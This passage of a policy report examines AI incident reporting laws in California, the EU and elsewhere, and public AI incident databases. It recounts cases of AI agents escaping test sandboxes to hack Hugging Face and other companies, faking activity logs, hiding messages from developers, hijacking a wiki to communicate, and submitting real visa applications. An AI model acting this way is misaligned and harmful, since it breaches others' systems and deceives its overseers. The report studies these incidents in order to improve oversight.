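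Secrecy also harms the public less here than it would after a chemical leak, because few people could protect themselves by learning that a model had deceived its developer.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for government. Policymakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a way to check. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned before the legislature passed SB 53. In this view, the state is the main audience for the evidence, and confidential reports can serve it well. Some of the Carnegie report's writers have since moved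 to organizations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services.

But the danger of revealing some details does not justify withholding the whole report. EPCRA's trade secret rules let companies withhold one detail while the rest of the form stays public, and SB 53 treats the documents that developers publish similarly. California could extend this approach to incident reports. Once the immediate danger had passed, it could name the developer, the model and the type of incident but withhold the method. This disclosure might still deter some companies from reporting borderline cases, but the state could reduce the problem by defining incidents more precisely and penalizing failures to report.

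Secrecy also makes oversight depend heavily on one reader, the Office of Emergency Services. If the office misunderstands a report or has too few technical staff to follow it up, no newspaper or rival developer will notice. The Carnegie report lists how the state sorts incident information among the choices that will shape California's management of AI risk for years. It also says the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

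### Industry's objections and federal preemption

Lawyers who advise AI companies have focused on the differences between states. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, and Wiley calls New York's version another unique standard. These differences make incident reporting only modestly harder, because the three states use the same definition and ask for nearly the same facts. The Illinois audit and the separate registrations add more work.

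An earlier version of SB 53 would have applied its "large developer" duties only to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a threshold added to avoid overburdening startups, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final act raised the threshold to $500 million. The earlier version would also have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded their capability thresholds, and whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The final act does not expressly require either disclosure, though a large developer's summary of its results might reveal that a model had exceeded a threshold.

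A federal law could override all three acts. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. According to IAPP, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that targets state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. The order could pressure states, but it did not repeal their laws. Governor Hochul signed New York's act a week later, and Illinois followed in July 2026. That September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) still referred to "inaction by Congress".

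California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule with equivalent or stricter incident reporting standards, and developers can then comply by following that rule instead, even if it doesn't require them to report to California. The state's annual total covers only incidents the office has reviewed, so it might leave out incidents from these developers. The total could then fall simply because companies had begun reporting to the federal government. Illinois provides a similar option, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

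### California's November 2026 recommendations

Less than a year after SB 53 took effect, California's government concluded that the law was not enough. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order in September after reports that people had tried to use AI products to make biological weapons and that AI agents had defeated companies' security measures. He had also just signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying organizations to check AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Both laws could increase the number of independent checkers, but SB 53 only requires large developers to explain their approach to using them.

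On November 18, 2026, California released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report from its Government Operations Agency. Gillian Hadfield, one of the scholars who proposed a national model registry, was among the report's four outside advisers. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, so that they no longer write all their own rules. Companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input, and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

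These measures address the weakness that the Midas Project's complaint exposed. If the state wrote the minimum standard, a developer could no longer protect itself by promising less. Several also go well beyond disclosure, as critics of the Toxics Release Inventory and of the worst-case scenario rules thought governments should have done.

The report also recommends wider incident reporting. Newsom's office said that in dozens of recent incidents, models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Many of these could fall outside SB 53's definition of an incident if nobody was injured and the model did not deceive its developer. The governor's recommendations do not include public access to incident reports, so with a wider definition the state might learn much more but the public only slightly more.

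Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, promised to move quickly on legislation. "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety," Becerra said, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI developers, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using existing powers. The Office of Emergency Services must also begin its annual incident reports in January, so legislators may soon learn how many incidents have met the current definition.

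## The Hugging Face breach of 2026: who had to be told

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California had required developers to report critical safety incidents since January, but state officials said this one did not qualify. OpenAI informed the European Commission, although it is unclear whether EU law required it to. Most of what the public knows comes from documents that the two companies and researchers invited by OpenAI chose to publish.

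### Who learned what, and when

Hugging Face knew about the breach before it knew whose AI agent was responsible. The attack ran from July 9 to July 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent running on an unknown model.

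*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff were investigating an escape from one of their own test environments when they asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials they had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized on July 20 that both companies were looking at the same event. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day.

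| Date | Who was told | By whom | Duty to tell them |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Law enforcement, Hugging Face's users and the public | Hugging Face | Probably none yet, since it was still checking whether the attack had reached customer data |
| July 20–21 | Hugging Face, that the models were OpenAI's | OpenAI | None in the AI laws |
| By July 21 | European Commission | OpenAI | Unclear, under the EU's AI Act |
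| July 21 | The public | OpenAI | None |
| Late July | Owners of other online services where the models had used accounts | OpenAI | None in the AI laws |
| Late August | The public, in more detail | METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI let in | None |

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI also said it had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities. These may or may not have included California's Office of Emergency Services.

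Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counted the delay from the attack. By Willison's chronology, nearly all of that time passed before OpenAI understood what had happened, and it then told Hugging Face within about a day. A law requiring notice within an hour of discovery would have helped Hugging Face very little unless it also required developers to monitor their tests closely enough to discover an escape. However, OpenAI may have had earlier warnings. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the news site Mission Local, reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had detected irregular activity in May.

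The July 16 notice was useful even though it didn't name the attacker. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to check their accounts for unusual activity. A chemical plant's emergency notice must also include precautions, and in both cases people can follow the advice without knowing what caused the incident.

### Why California did not require a report

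At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, and the attack physically injured nobody.

The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion may be narrower than that, because it covers tests designed to provoke deception of the developer and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability. METR later reported that agents had left one another secret messages inside OpenAI's systems and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. Snow testified about two weeks before that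 report came out.

Even so, OpenAI would have had to report the deception only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, a proposal from the legal think tank LawAI, says a developer cannot make that judgment with confidence. SB 53 also covers only frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the breach passed that threshold, so the law might not have covered it.

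The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible when criminals break into an AI company, but less persuasive when the company's own models carry out the break-in. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

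New York and Illinois will not close the gap in January, because they use essentially the same definition with a shorter deadline. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

Older American laws do not fill the gap either. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. Both duties depend on an incident's consequences, so a company that sees alarming behavior in a test may not have to tell anyone.

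### A chemical release needs no victim

Under EPCRA, a plant must report a chemical release that exceeds the listed quantity and could expose people off the site, even if nobody is harmed. EPA decided in advance what quantity was dangerous, so the operator only has to estimate the weight released, whereas SB 53 leaves the developer to judge the danger after the incident.

By this standard the Hugging Face breach was not a near miss, because the models reached beyond OpenAI's systems and affected another company. It was a near miss only in relation to the mass casualties that SB 53 mostly addresses.

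EPCRA's exemption for releases that stay on the site would be a poor rule to copy. It would excuse a developer whose model broke out of a test environment but stayed inside the company's network, as happened at the start of this breach. Federal guidance published in October 2026 is broader, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not they affect anyone outside. A "control near-miss" is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

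LawAI proposes a list of reportable events, similar to the list of chemicals in community right-to-know law. Developers would report unauthorized access to unreleased model weights, a model evading its developer's controls, a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself, and disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not harm resulted. Investigators can observe these events, so companies would have less room to dispute whether one had occurred.

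The list would still need some equivalent of EPA's minimum quantity. Forlini reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed. If every failed attempt to get around a control were reportable, one training run might produce more reports than the office could handle. The law could instead require a report of each success, such as reaching a computer that the model had no permission to use, and only a total for repeated failures.

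This case shows why EPCRA also requires a written follow-up. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on July 27 and later corrected the attack's duration, its description of the datasets and, on July 30, its account of other organizations' part in the event. Under SB 53 a developer may amend its first report but does not have to.

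### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

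*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular use, such as screening job applicants. They added the rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT and kept the old definition. Harm to property is the only part of the definition that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face breach, but "property" seems to mean physical objects in this part of the law, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

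The Commission reads the law more broadly. Its guidelines cover serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and so does the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that OpenAI signed. Neither document binds a court. Herbosch argues that a model can be the attacker as well as the target, because the guidelines mention both the theft of model weights and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment.

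A second obstacle was that the AI Act mainly applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI described the more powerful model in the breach as an internal prototype it never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released it on July 9. Herbosch argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole event under the act, including the internal model's role. If OpenAI had been testing only the internal model, the duty to report would have been much more doubtful.

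OpenAI told the Commission anyway. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately before the companies' incidents became public, and would send more information. If so, the Commission heard about the Hugging Face breach within about two days of OpenAI tracing the escape.

The AI Office later found that the documents the two companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. It sent them formal requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting. The Office has had enforcement powers over these developers since August, so it can now require answers.

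OpenAI has been less consistent in reporting other incidents. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

OpenAI did file an EU incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over for two months and used to message one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Code of Practice allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing from the wiki and caused no measurable harm, so neither deadline obviously applied. The Commission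 would not say when it received the report. Like California's incident reports, EU reports go to officials, and the public learns about them only if someone discloses them.

### The disclosures that followed

On July 30 Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta disclosed a similar event at about the same time. In October Anthropic published a longer account of unintended actions by its models. Hoefer describes one case in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

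Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a two-month delay, but Anthropic did not know about the tip for nearly all of that time.

Other delays are harder to excuse. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

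In July, KQED warned that Google, Meta and other developers might have incidents to disclose even though they had said nothing. Google and Meta both turned out to have such incidents.

### What voluntary publication achieved and left out

Publication gave outsiders a detailed account of an event that no American AI law required anyone to report. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaws its models had used, so the maker could fix them for its other customers. Officials could also act on the published account. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September, and OpenAI had received a subpoena by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

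But OpenAI largely controlled what outsiders saw. In late July, Forlini contrasted Hugging Face's long technical report with the seven bullet points OpenAI had added to its announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the breach while the company was investigating. OpenAI later published the technical report it had promised.

According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the outside investigation by METR and Redwood to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They published valuable findings about the agents' behavior but could say little about the company's, which a regulator would also want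 to know about when deciding whether to trust OpenAI with the next test.

Voluntary publication also depends on the company finding the incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered the German wiki. Nobody can estimate how many similar events remain unknown, because the published cases are those that a developer, victim or researcher happened to notice and decided to disclose.

### Proposed repairs

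Most of the proposals would tell governments more, and few would tell the public anything directly. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, makes seven recommendations:

1. Developers should have to report near misses.
2. The rules should cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
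4. Outsiders should be able to identify more reliably whose agent did something.
5. The rules should specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Governments should try out safe harbors, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Developers should have to plan repairs, with follow-up checks, and the industry should share the lessons.

The first two of the seven recommendations would bring the Hugging Face breach under the law. Better identification could have spared Hugging Face several days of wondering who had attacked it. Regulators and other developers would learn more, but none of the recommendations calls for notifying the public.

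OpenAI made a narrower request in August. It asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

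This would cover the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the visa applications, the false police tip or the German wiki, because none of those threatened confidential information. OpenAI did not ask for incident reports to be made public, so under the present law only officials would see them. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites one expert who suggested that the new rules might also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors could struggle to afford them. This concern is a reason to look closely at the cost of monitoring, but it is a poor argument against reporting an attack after it has happened.

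LawAI's amendments would go further by letting the Office of Emergency Services demand records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, and publish its findings. The office could also send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness, and would publish anonymized findings promptly as well as once a year. Of these proposals, LawAI's would give the public the most information, though only officials would receive the reports themselves. The state's November recommendations would expand incident reporting but would not make the reports public.

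The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting them to federal officials. According to Hoefer, the guidance that defines control incidents is voluntary. It invites companies to share reports with three federal agencies, preserve evidence and analyze causes before they restart a system. Until Congress passes a law, it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused to disclose an incident.

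Merken and Scarcella describe two federal proposals. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. They do not say whether the public would see the reports. The other proposal would let the secretary of commerce seek evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions, but this would inform only the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) had earlier supported a federal hub where people could voluntarily report serious AI risks and harms, mainly so that the government could analyze them and set standards.

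### Would confidentiality make reports more candid?

A good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the breach. OpenAI had published its account of the breach without any state law requiring it, and other developers' lawyers will have noticed that a lawsuit followed.

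Several proposals would therefore protect companies that report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests shielding them from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they participate in good faith. Herbosch cites aviation, where people who report have safe harbor from sanctions, and proposes a milder version in which the AI Office would presume good faith and focus on monitoring.

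There is little evidence that this would work for AI. Under the EU's Code of Practice a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but OpenAI still filed none about RubyGems. The uncertain definition may explain that better than fear of punishment. The AI Office was also dissatisfied with what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, which suggests that companies may not give a regulator a full account even in private. Aviation is an imperfect guide because many of its reports come from individual pilots and mechanics, who can describe mistakes their employer would prefer to hide, whereas an AI developer's reports go through its lawyers first.

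The proposals also combine two protections that a law could separate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine safety-critical industries, treats enforcement and the anonymity of reporters as separate design choices. A state could promise not to use a company's analysis of its own mistakes against it in court and still publish the date, the developer, the model and the kind of incident. In the Hugging Face case, those facts gave an attacker little help, and both companies had published most of them within a week of July 16.

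The case for keeping the rest confidential is stronger, at least for a time. OpenAI would have been reckless to publish the software flaws before anyone could fix them, and its engineers might write more frankly if they knew rivals and plaintiffs would not read every line. But a company that conceals an incident or reports it late should lose the safe harbor. Otherwise, it could wait to see whether outsiders found the incident and claim protection only if they did.

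## Public databases of AI incidents

California and the EU keep developers' incident reports confidential, so the public relies mainly on open databases compiled from news stories. Anyone can search these databases, and the entries often name the company or product involved. They are useful for finding and studying individual cases, but they cannot show by themselves whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because the number of entries also depends on how many people use AI and how many incidents the press reports.

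### The three main collections

The AI Incident Database is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit. People submit news articles, and sometimes court filings, academic papers or social media posts, and human editors decide what to include. An event qualifies if it involves alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The editors number each incident, and had reached number 1,828 by mid-November 2026. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors.

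The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger, automated collection called the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-monitoring service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident is an event that has harmed people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, while a hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026.

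That total includes hazards as well as harmful events. Hazards made up more than a third of the entries in spring 2026, and the models apply the term loosely. In November they used it for Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data center parts and for a forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years.

The third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, is an independent public spreadsheet that accepts submissions from the public. The initials stand for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, so it also covers disputes and automated systems that are not AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an incident, which requires a "sudden" event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". This definition excludes slow harm and anything a company keeps secret.

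### How an incident gets in

On November 9, 2026, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. It was the service's first day, and nobody was hurt. The crash is Incident 1825 in the AI Incident Database.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters an incident must pass to enter a database. It has to be detectable, somebody has to recognize it as an AI failure, and a record of it has to survive. Then the record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition.

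The bus crash easily passed the early filters. Six passengers, an operator and a safety officer were on board to notice it. It could be attributed to AI because the bus was driving itself, although the city did not yet know what had gone wrong. The city disclosed the crash because it had to explain why it was suspending the service. The database was less certain to capture it, since the report was a Japanese notice on a city website, but some contributors use keyword alerts and translation software to find foreign cases. The crash was in scope because the definition includes near harm and property damage.

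Other incidents take years to enter the database. Police in Maryland allegedly relied on a facial recognition lead when they wrongly arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and the case did not enter the database until 2026. Cases like this can be hard to attribute to AI because suspects deal with police officers and may never learn that the lead came from software.

The effects of the filters multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dramatic incident has a 90 percent chance of passing each of the six filters and a subtle one has a 50 percent chance. About 53 percent of the dramatic incidents would reach the database, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the subtle ones.

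Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to over-record sudden, novel and obviously AI-related harm to individual English speakers with the means to complain. One of their examples is an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral. Cases of bias that reach court have a moderate chance of inclusion. The databases mostly miss slow harm spread over many people, especially those who are poor or live in remote places. For instance, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country might penalize everyone from certain postcodes. If no applicant can afford to pursue it and no journalist reports it, the lender might eventually replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern. This ranking is a judgment, since nobody has a complete list of AI harms to check the databases against.

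### Why a count can rise

The AI Incident Database is growing faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025, and a later *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 148 for May to July 2026. The editors added about 210 more in the next three and a half months.

Daniel Atherton, who works on the database, warned readers not to treat clusters of entries as measures of how often harm occurs. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press and worked backward through older cases. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 entries came from Kosovo.

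The OECD's monitor can also count one event several times. It groups articles for only four days, so a lawsuit filed months after a death may appear as a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches. After removing duplicates and general articles, they had three individual cases.

Even without duplicates, the number of entries in a database would be hard to interpret, because it depends on how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and what share of the harmful events the database records. In this example, with invented numbers, a database has 10 entries in the first year and 20 in the second.

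| | Uses of AI | Harmful events per million uses | Share recorded | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Second year, if use doubled | 2 million | 100 | 10% | 20 |
| Second year, if reporting doubled | 1 million | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Second year, if AI became more dangerous | 1 million | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Second year, if use quadrupled and AI became safer | 4 million | 50 | 10% | 20 |

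Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell which of these happened. In the bottom row, each use is half as dangerous as before, yet the count has doubled. A rate is the number of harmful events divided by the amount of use, so calculating one requires a figure for use. Even with that figure, nobody could distinguish better reporting from greater danger without knowing what share of events went unrecorded.

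The OECD makes a different comparison on its site, noting that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This measures incidents against the amount of AI news rather than the amount of AI use. A boom in stories about AI investment would lower the share even if AI were causing more harm per use. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) more cautiously describes its results as shifts in media attention among 14 themes.

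### Estimating the missing denominator

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to work around the gap. An analyst first writes a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast each changed. If the evidence can't narrow an estimate to within a factor of 100, the analyst gives no answer.

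Self-driving cars are the easiest case, because federal rules require companies to report certain crashes. Companies reported 537 crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The researchers estimate that the distance these cars drove rose from 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period, so the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4. The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate, which the researchers made by scaling up figures announced by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry. Using only the higher share would give about 7.5 crashes per million miles, which is still lower than the 2024 rate.

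The researchers also estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when Americans came to them for support. Working mainly from figures published by OpenAI, they estimated that this happened in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The number of conversations in which a chatbot could have failed this way tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated failure rate fell from about 60 to 33 percent.

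Those totals are uncertain. They depend on the assumption that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, and the failure rates are probably too high because they come from conversations that OpenAI had described as challenging. But even if the 2024 estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still have been 24,000 failures that year, compared with two entries in the database.

The method could not establish a trend for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies or for deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce how often they use AI and their failed attempts usually go unreported. Cyberattacks are one of the most important hazards and are among the catastrophic risks that the state laws address.

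### Borrowing from disease surveillance

Health agencies have a similar problem during an epidemic, when the number of known cases depends partly on how many people get tested. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the agencies' methods in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They propose placing each type of incident in one of six phases, from no evidence that it has happened, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control. A government could then investigate the rapidly expanding types first, even without knowing their exact rates.

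The researchers tested this on self-driving cars in California, where companies that test on public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12 (1 would be a perfect match), and allowing for delays in press coverage hardly improved the match. When the researchers used fixed rules to assign phases to both series, the phases agreed in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

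Some of the mismatch may be because the database also included Tesla crashes under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. Even so, press reports were a very poor substitute for mandatory reports.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should decide the phase, using the database as one source among several. They tried this themselves by reading individual entries, and picked out Waymo's first reported incident in California, the arrival of its rival Cruise, and Cruise's exit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Two of the three matched important changes in the state's collision data, but the test was weak because the researchers had already analyzed that data.

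News coverage can also present such judgments as better supported than they are. In early 2026 a post on the database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

Abraham and colleagues want governments to require standardized reports of all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days depending on severity. They also suggest rewarding companies that disclose near misses and supporting independent databases that can be used to check what companies report.

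### Disagreements over what to count

Sidhu and colleagues compared the main definitions, classification schemes and reporting rules for AI incidents and found little consistency. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm has occurred, while the AI Incident Database includes near harm, so their totals measure different things. Nobody has settled whether the same failure in a thousand copies of one model is one incident or a thousand. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for this.

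The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but its editors have not applied any of them to every entry. MIT researchers use language models to classify the database's reports under five schemes (MIT, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026).

Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines for companies and a common template for reports, both as starting points. A template would make incidents easier to compare, but it would not measure how much AI systems are used.

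### Press reports compared with the Toxics Release Inventory

Plants must file signed forms for the Toxics Release Inventory, but an entry in an AI incident database usually comes from a journalist's report. A developer with no entries may be careful, may have few users, or may have kept its incidents quiet. EPA could estimate how many companies had failed to file, but nobody can estimate how many AI incidents are missing from the databases.

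AI developers could supply the missing denominator for incident rates by publishing how many conversations or agent tasks each product handled in a year, much as plants report changes in their output. These figures would reveal some commercial information but be of little use to an attacker.

Companies might also benefit from better figures. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argues that without good government statistics, people will blame the most responsible companies for harm done by the least responsible (Bloomberg Government, *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*).

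The databases also record hazards later than chemical inventories do, because a model that could help someone make a weapon has no entry until a reporter or contributor notices an incident involving it. Past incidents are a reasonable guide to common harms such as scams, but a catastrophe may have no precedent.

Press-based collection does have one advantage, which is that the companies involved don't decide what goes in.

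### Incidents beyond frontier models

The open databases cover many incidents that the state laws leave out. Scams and impersonation were the largest group among Atherton's 148 entries, with 27 cases, and another 18 involved vehicles, robots and other physical systems. Cloning a voice or driving a bus doesn't require a frontier model. The AI Incident Database also includes ordinary pollution, from gas turbines that xAI reportedly ran without a permit to power a data center.

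In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's law is too narrow because it selects models by the resources needed to train them. The risk from an AI agent depends more on how independently it acts, which tools it can use and where people deploy it. Developers also can't easily observe what happens to a model after someone downloads it. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reports from the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy models, and a system that keeps the burden of reporting low.

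Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database supports their argument, although it involved frontier models. In late October 2026, agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. The state laws require reports from developers, but here another company was operating the models. The public knows about the episode because Epoch AI published an account of it. Epoch AI did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved, so nobody can add the incident to a particular developer's record.

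A wider duty to report would produce many more reports. The OECD's monitor already adds nearly 30 entries a day from the news alone, and officials reading every report by hand might overlook the serious cases. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge this burden, but also cite the argument that harms that look minor individually can be severe in total. A government could ask for a short standard form for most incidents and a full account only of serious ones. The short forms would rarely explain why a system failed, but combined with data on how much each product is used, they could show which products fail most often.

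## Publishing what dangerous things a model can do

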